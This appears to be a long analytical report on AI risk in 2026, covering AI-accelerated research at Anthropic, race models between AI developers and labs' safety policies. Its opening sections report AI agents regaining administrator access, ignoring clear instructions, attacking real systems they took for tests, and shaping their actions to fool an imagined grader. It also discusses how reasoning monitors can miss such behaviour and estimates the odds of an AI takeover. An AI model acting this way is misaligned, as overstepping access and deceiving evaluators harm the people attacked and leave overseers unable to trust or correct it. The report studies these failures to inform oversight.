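Astra had a clean record when OpenAI tested it in a scenario like July's. This is encouraging, particularly because the model whose agents regained administrator access on 19 July came from the same family. OpenAI says the two models had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, which may explain why they behaved differently.

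A test can easily miss rare behaviour. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. A test of 1,000 runs would miss a fault that rare about 96 per cent of the time, but the fault would occur about 40 times a day at a company whose customers start a million runs daily.

Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, because more runs don't solve it. Training against misbehaviour could even make the problem worse, since a model that learned to avoid misbehaving only where somebody is likely to check would get the same perfect score as one that learned to avoid it everywhere. The July agents never hid their reasoning, but they worked hard to make their actions look right to a grader they imagined was watching. They were trying to pass a hacking test, but a model could use the same skill to pass a safety test.

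This is why evaluators read a model's reasoning as well as watch what it does. OpenAI says the monitor it now runs on that reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it says so in hindsight, knowing what pattern to look for. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the test continue. Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, so reading a model's reasoning may catch less with Astra than it would have in July.

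Anthropic's incidents show that the opposite mistake is also dangerous. Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it had decided they were fake. A model that has learned to expect tests may treat a real company as part of a test, and its good behaviour then depends on telling the two apart, which Mythos 5 failed to do. Developers can try to make their tests more realistic, but that makes it harder for a model to recognise when a system is real. Anthropic suggests that telling the models which systems were off limits would probably have kept them away from the internet. That might have worked on its models, but OpenAI's agents ignored clear instructions.

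Unplanned incidents avoid part of this problem because nobody staged them to test whether a model behaves well. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, including the motives behind them and how training produced those motives.

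## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Most of the reassuring statements about AI describe the present. Even Coxon and Hubinger think that current models pose little or no risk of extinction. But that reassurance lasts only until models become dangerous, and it is hard to predict when they will. For example, models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network sooner than AISI had expected.

Progress could come even faster through recursive self-improvement, in which each better model speeds up the research that leads to the next. But this loop can also lose speed, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it was with the previous one. If each improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, it arrives in 80 per cent of the time, and the gaps between models keep shrinking. At 1.8 times as much work, it takes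 120 per cent of the time, so progress slows even as AI does more of the research. Evidence that AI has sped up research is therefore not enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing the data.

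On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so that people can compare models released years apart. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If this pace holds, progress that would have taken four years at the old rate will take about 25 months, or between about 17 and 32 months across the confidence interval.

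METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate, and without its help Anthropic would be improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the old rate. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The AI is not yet making the most important contributions by itself. Staff told METR that it mainly works as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that one researcher said the company had found promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This suggests that an assistant can speed up research without having good judgement of its own, because researchers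 can test many bad ideas if trying each one takes little enough effort.

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms. It found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more information.

### How far to trust the factor of two

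The public can check very little of this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says people therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable worry about methods, but a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government or a second group of evaluators, who could keep it confidential.

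One weakness of the published part is that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which reinforcement learning improves most readily, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. METR accepts this but gives an example in which tests may instead understate the speed-up. Progress on mathematics tests has not sped up much, according to Rodriguez, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success.

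The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR included models from every developer, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that without that jump, the trend is also about 1.4 times the old one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that Anthropic let it publish only the test scores. This is a fair account of METR's reasoning, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR.

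Karthik Tadepalli, an outside economist, tried to use public data to check the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, find that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR has ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so both findings could be right. Imas and Garicano leave open how much AI contributed.

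Released models alone wouldn't have shown the change clearly. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's estimate also uses three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, and that METR says its estimate is higher because it included newer models.

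The most dramatic and least reliable estimate comes from informal polls on the company chat system at Anthropic, where staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR calls this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because speeding up one person doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. In an earlier survey by METR (2026), people reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

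It is therefore fairly clear that Anthropic has sped up partly because of AI, but much of the public evidence is still consistent with a speedup of only 1.4 times. At that rate, four years of progress at the old pace would take almost three years rather than two.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic has committed to watching for this in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains the threshold's two conditions. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and research automation must be a plausible cause. Using the fastest earlier rate makes a false alarm from a slow baseline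 less likely.

In August Anthropic said in a public risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

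METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still low. METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one.

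By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, and based that judgment on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. So Anthropic, which holds the unredacted evidence, now agrees with METR on the main point.

### From a doubled rate to superintelligence

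Cotra considers METR's report much more important than the attack on Hugging Face. Her argument is that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two:

1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so they must be improving more than twice as fast for the total to double. If algorithms used to provide half of the progress, for example, they must now be improving three times as fast.
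2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so they need ever more help from AI just to keep up the faster pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies their labour by about ten.

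The result depends heavily on the second step. Tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times the labour, instead of nine, if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, and 27 times if it mattered half as much. Cotra says her estimate is very uncertain, though she notes that it matches the staff's own figure of 12 surprisingly well. The match adds little support for her estimate, because METR considers the polls weak evidence.

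Some independent evidence supports a smaller effect. Anthropic said that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to this figure and found that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if each line was worth as much as before (Kwa, 2026). That is a large assumption, since AI models can write more code than a task needs, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

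Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will compound. Rodriguez describes how this might go. Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year. If its speed keeps doubling, the next two years' worth of progress takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. However many of these periods follow, they total less than a year, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never reaches 1. An extrapolation of this kind can therefore put superintelligence within a year, as Cotra's does.

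Cotra herself calls that extrapolation naive. Anthropic has doubled its speed about once, which is very little evidence that each later doubling will take half as long as the one before. Some steps also take time no matter how good the researchers are. A training run that lasts weeks can't fit into a cycle of days unless somebody shortens it. But METR doesn't rule out much faster progress in the next six months, and it saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further. So although the extrapolation is a poor forecast, it is a reason to check the rate of progress often.

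### Hours on a test, minutes at work

The loop can close only if AI takes over work that people still do, so it matters how much an agent can finish without help. METR usually measures this with the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model works.

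These horizons have grown from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 last February, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. But the 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which METR had enlarged only that January, so the collection could not measure its horizon precisely. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

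Ramez Naam thinks the bigger problem is that the tasks are too tidy. He wrote after METR's report on Anthropic, and he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research:

| Tasks | Success rate | Length in human time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test, Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | About 12 hours |
| METR's test, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | About 4 hours |
| Real work at OpenAI | 80% | About 16 minutes |
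| Real work at Google | 80% | About 9 minutes |

The figure for OpenAI includes Naam's allowance for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. He finds that the horizons predicted from the newest models' index scores are 33 times as long as these results for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that OpenAI's actual horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

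His figures are consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic. An assistant that reliably does nine-minute jobs can save a researcher hours every day, and METR found that most of the speed-up comes from assistance. But the figures are evidence against a rapid runaway. If AI makes four fifths of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the rest to people, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not get it past five times without taking over the remaining fifth.

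OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research, but the same update shows its agents improving rapidly. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can finish about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

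The two trends are compatible because Naam looks at tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. Getting an agent to succeed occasionally at long tasks seems easier than making it dependable at short ones. Someone who runs ten attempts and keeps the best may gain a lot from occasional success, but only if the attempts are easy to check. Naam's evidence is therefore strongest for research that is hard to check.

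If he is right, the forecasts may just be too early. He points out that even a hundredfold gap is about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five, which would take two and a half years to close if the real horizon doubled every six months.

### How soon?

Several informed people have shortened their forecasts since METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that a company will build it within the next year.

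The report gives reason to reconsider earlier scepticism. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely, but said that a real one would radically shorten the expected time to powerful AI. Cotra now estimates an even larger speed-up, though her estimate is indirect and doesn't prove that the doubt was mistaken in April. Lee's warning about noisy time horizons also dates from April, before METR had seen Anthropic's internal data, but the problem he described has since become worse.

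According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude led almost none of the company's research at the start of the year and about a quarter by August, always under human supervision. Extrapolating from those figures, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. In *AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters, a speed-up like the one METR found does not occur until early 2027. Events are therefore a few months ahead of the scenario by that measure, but far behind it by Naam's measure of real work.

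Several of these forecasts rely on the same redacted report or on Anthropic's own figures, so they are less independent than they look. The forecasts also predict different milestones. An AI that leads research under supervision might still depend on people for the most important judgements, and even a fully automated laboratory might run into diminishing returns before it produced a superintelligence.

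As with Hubinger's estimate, the odds of disaster depend heavily on timing. Shlegeris thinks AIs would probably take over if a company built superintelligence in the next year, so his one-in-three forecast implies a more than one-in-six chance of a takeover. Someone persuaded by Naam would put the chance far lower. But Naam's evidence is about how soon such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

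## Does competition make AI less safe in theory?

Whether people could control a superintelligence would depend partly on how careful its builders were, and a company that fears losing a race may be less careful. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this trade-off. The models show what must be true for competition to make AI more dangerous, though several of those assumptions are disputed. They can't be used to estimate how large the danger is, because nobody has measured most of their inputs.

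### A race between two teams

An early model of this kind is still a good starting point. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
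- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety. Otherwise there is a disaster. A winner at safety 0.7 therefore causes a disaster 30 per cent of the time.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- If another team succeeds, a loser gets 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

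Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *d* and the enmity *e*. The follower can try to overtake or stay back:

1. To overtake, it has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, so its safety must be just below *s* − *d*. That is also its chance of success, and so its expected payoff.
2. If it stays back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
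3. It stays back if *s* − *d* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, capped at 1.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a wide lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.3. That would give the follower an expected payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.18 for staying behind. With a narrow lead of 0.08, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. The leader wins in both cases, so the extra danger comes entirely from the threat of being overtaken.

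The useful part of this result is the ratio. A race becomes more dangerous when the lead shrinks or losing matters more. The 90 per cent is not a forecast, because the units of capability and safety are arbitrary.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then assign each team's capability at random and calculate the average risk. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

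| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. More information also tends to increase the danger. A leader that can see a rival close behind will cut its precautions sharply, while a team without that information has to set its precautions for an average race.

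Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the bigger risks. If skill also matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner of a large field is rarely weak. And when enmity between teams is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

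The finding about information depends on the teams choosing once and never reacting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and finds nearly the reverse. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to keep up. The assumption that firms can react seems closer to the present industry, where companies release models every few months.

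### The Chicago study

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda of the University of Chicago and their co-author Polborn, models how AI firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

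When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. A firm that moves resources from safety to speed gets the whole benefit of its better chance of winning but bears only part of the added danger.

When enough firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for the winner. Suppose, in an invented example, that the prize is worth 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 30, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40 per cent. Winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6. But a firm that drops out while others race still faces the catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −12. If it stays in as one of five equal competitors, it also has a one-in-five chance of the prize, which raises its expected payoff to −10.8. So it stays if doing so raises the chance of catastrophe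 by less than about 4 percentage points. This would explain how an executive can sincerely call the race a mistake and still take part in it.

According to the study, slowing firms down by taking away their resources doesn't always help. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make AGI safer as well as quicker to arrive. It makes AGI more dangerous only when the number of firms is above the critical number. A plausible reason is that firms with a prize worth having will spend some of the extra money on protecting it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers, a cautious public project or one firm's believable promise to go slowly can sometimes help. Such a promise should lead the firm's competitors to slow down too.

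Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one of three laboratories slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. But the 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative. The finding that a common rule slows development more than one company's restraint is more credible than either percentage.

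### Are two rivals worse than ten?

Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, and the least careful player determines the risk for everyone. A lone developer is safest and two rivals are the worst case, but adding more makes the race less reckless. With ten competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so a player gains less by cutting corners.

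This holds only if winning matters fairly little compared with surviving. Polborn's formula suggests that a third competitor reduces the danger when the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe, and increases it when the benefit is larger. The Chicago study also uses a different mechanism, in which new firms divide a fixed pool of resources. So theory supports the claim that some competition is more dangerous than none, but it doesn't settle whether a government should prefer three frontier laboratories to six.

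### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Martin describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the same result for two competing economies. Each wants the largest possible lead in capability, and safety work slows progress, so an economy that pauses alone loses ground. The derivation is correct, but the quantity each side tries to maximise doesn't account for disaster.

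*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes the risk that the winner loses control of its AI. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. If one side wins and keeps control of its AI, it gains something and the other side loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, both suffer a disaster. The table shows one side's average payoff when winning is worth 10, a disaster is worth −90, and each side is equally likely to win if both build.

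| What the two sides do | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other pauses | +5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses, the other builds | −14 | −26 |

If the chance of losing control is 5 per cent, building is better whatever the other side does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, building is better only if the other side builds, so each side would rather pause if it could be sure that the other would. This is called an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The first game becomes the second when the chance of losing control equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from a disaster, which is 10 per cent in this example.

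In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so a treaty needs penalties for cheating. In an assurance game, neither side wants to cheat as long as it can see that the other isn't building, so the main difficulty is verification.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster was already as bad for the winner as for anyone else, but teams still cut corners because someone always builds the AI. The assurance objection therefore changes two assumptions, so that a disaster does the winner considerable harm and competitors can choose not to build the AI. With both changes, it can be stable for all competitors to hold back, though it is still stable for all of them to race.

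*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replies that the catastrophe falls on every player and so cancels out of each one's decision. The table shows that this is right when a player's rival is going to build anyway, because the catastrophe is then equally likely whether or not the player joins in, and the player's choice affects only who wins. But if the rival is ready to pause, the catastrophe happens only if the player builds, so it doesn't cancel out. *Strategic Preemption* therefore explains why a race is hard to leave once it is under way, but it doesn't prove that no agreement could hold.

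Fudenberg and Koh show that profit-seeking firms could also end up in an assurance game. In their model, a safety threshold advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. As an invented example, suppose that racing for a year raises a firm's profits by about 65 per cent and lowers its rival's by about a third, and that the threshold advances half as fast as AI can. If being past the threshold carries an annual risk of disaster below about 5 per cent, firms can't sustain permanent restraint. Between about 5 and 25 per cent, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above that, restraint is stable but unconditional racing is not. Faster progress on safety lowers both limits, so safety research makes restraint easier to sustain as well as reducing the danger directly.

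People seem to copy their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This gives some support to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that racing is often against a country's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race. But players can also copy a rival's caution, although one who is losing may be the hardest to reassure.

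A more serious problem with applying the assurance game to AI is that both sides have to believe in the danger. Someone who agrees with Huang that the chance of doom is zero sees at best a prisoner's dilemma, however worried the other side is. The same goes for someone who values winning enormously. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that an individual leader might expect superintelligence to save him from ageing and death. If winning is as good as a disaster is bad, the crossover moves from 10 to 50 per cent. In Polborn's model, too, the amount of restraint the group can sustain depends on the player who most wants to win.

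### If the winner's lead doesn't last

All these races depend on a prize for coming first. If competitors can copy a breakthrough within weeks, coming first may be worth little. In the two-team model, fast copying is equivalent to lower enmity, because a team that loses the race but soon catches up loses little. With the narrow lead of 0.08, reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.8.

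Gan's calculations suggest that this assumption matters a great deal. At the racing pace, a laboratory accepts another month's delay only if it reduces risk by about 11 times as much as the laboratory would require if there were no prize for arriving first. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce a race that fast, so the figure shows how much a prize would have to matter to cause such a race, not how much it actually matters. In the model, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Gan notes that real open releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can use them too.

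But fast followers also keep leads small. If enmity falls to 0.1 and the lead shrinks to 0.01, the leader's safety is back at 0.1. A short-lived prize can still be worth racing for, and the few profitable months before rivals catch up seem to be enough now. The industry might then run many small races instead of one large one.

The winner-takes-all assumption could hold for the later systems that worry Amodei and Hubinger, even if it is wrong about today's products. Followers can copy a chatbot, but a company whose AI did most of its research might pull further ahead each month. If so, today's calm market is poor evidence of how companies would behave near the end of the race.

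### If safety pays

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team loses one unit of speed for every unit of safety it gains. Some safety work slows a team much less than that. An agent that does what its user wants is both safer and more useful, and better ways of understanding a network may also help engineers improve it. A participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 report, similarly argued that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world.

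If adding a unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the follower has to give up twice as much safety to make up the same lead. The leader in the narrow race can then maintain a safety of 0.2 instead of 0.1. If the reduction is a tenth of a unit, the leader can maintain complete safety. If safety doesn't reduce speed, the two no longer conflict, and competition might even improve safety, as Amodei hopes.

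However, companies will do the safety work that improves their products with or without a race. Competition threatens the rest, such as waiting an extra two months to study a model that already seems to work. Its effect on safety therefore depends on that remaining work rather than on the average cost of safety. Companies could get better at making AI obey instructions and still face pressure to skip those last checks.

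Customers could also help offset the cost of safety by paying more for a careful company's products. They have good reason to pay for safeguards that protect them, such as those that stop an agent from leaking their files, but less reason to pay for protecting strangers from a catastrophe. They also can't easily judge whether a company is providing that wider protection.

Courts work differently, by making a disaster worse for the company that caused it than for its rivals. Suppose a court would fine the company a fifth of the value of winning. In the narrow race, the follower then finds overtaking less attractive, and the leader's safety rises from 0.1 to about 0.3. This modest fine has a large effect, but it works for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, not for a catastrophe too big for any company to pay for.

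In Gan's calculations, requiring safety work also lowers risk less than limiting speed does. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the amount in the main scenario, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common speed limit. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September, because it doesn't limit how fast each company can go.

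### How to tell which game the companies are playing

Mutual racing is stable in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so seeing companies race doesn't show which game they are in. Seeing one company pause shows little more. If it has several rivals and each expects the other rivals to keep racing, they will all keep racing in either game.

A better test would be an offer to stop on condition that everyone else does, with inspections that each side trusts. A company in an assurance game should accept, while a company in a prisoner's dilemma should look for ways to cheat. Nobody has run this test on the frontier laboratories. Short of that, researchers would have to measure several things:

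- **How likely the decision-makers think a disaster is, and how they compare it with winning.** This decides which side of the crossover each of them is on. Their private estimates matter more than their public ones, and the least worried person with the power to continue matters most.
- **How much a month's lead is worth.** Sales before and after a rival's release would show this for today's products. For AI that does research, the test is whether a lead grows or shrinks once a company has it.
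- **What the last safety checks cost.** Companies could record how many days each test or precaution delays a release, and what share of those days also improved the product.
- **How long a company can hide its progress.** Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. The gap between finishing a model and releasing it is a rough measure.

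Most of this information is inside the companies. Evaluators with the kind of access METR has at Anthropic could collect the second half of the list fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to learn what an executive would accept in exchange for winning.

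## What the laboratories have done under competition

Outsiders can see which rules a company has loosened or tightened and when it has stopped work, but not how much risk an executive would accept in order to win. The reasons for these decisions are harder to establish. A company that drops a precaution may be responding to a rival or saving money, or it may have decided that the precaution was useless. A company that pauses may be obeying a rule or recovering from an embarrassing incident.

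### Rules that mention rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI says it would:

1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed;
2. publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment;
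3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. 80,000 Hours summarizes the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which conveys the motive but leaves out all four conditions.

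The third condition makes the clause fairly reasonable when the risk is misuse. If criminals can already get a model that writes working attacks from another company, OpenAI's refusals protect fewer people. But when the risk is a system acting against its operators' intent, a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first. If OpenAI applies the condition honestly, it should rule out most loosening of the controls on a model's own behaviour. However, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, on advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the public could easily check only the second condition.

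The clause permits lowering a standard, and the stated reason is competition. But when OpenAI first had a model that might be Critical, in August 2026, it tightened its requirements.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Of all the changes in the companies' rules, this is the clearest case of competition weakening a promise. It resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic may also have come to believe that pausing alone does little good, though that too is a judgment about what competitors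 would do.

### Shorter tests and a disputed release

There is less evidence that companies have cut their testing. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*, OpenAI faced scrutiny in 2025 over compressed safety testing, and critics objected when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. At the time, the company was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent improvements to its models, alongside slower tests led by experts. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse. Competition probably contributed to the faster testing, since it is one reason to release models so often, but lower cost is another reason to automate tests.

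By autumn 2026, laboratories were publishing system cards on time. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 are dated the day each model came out.

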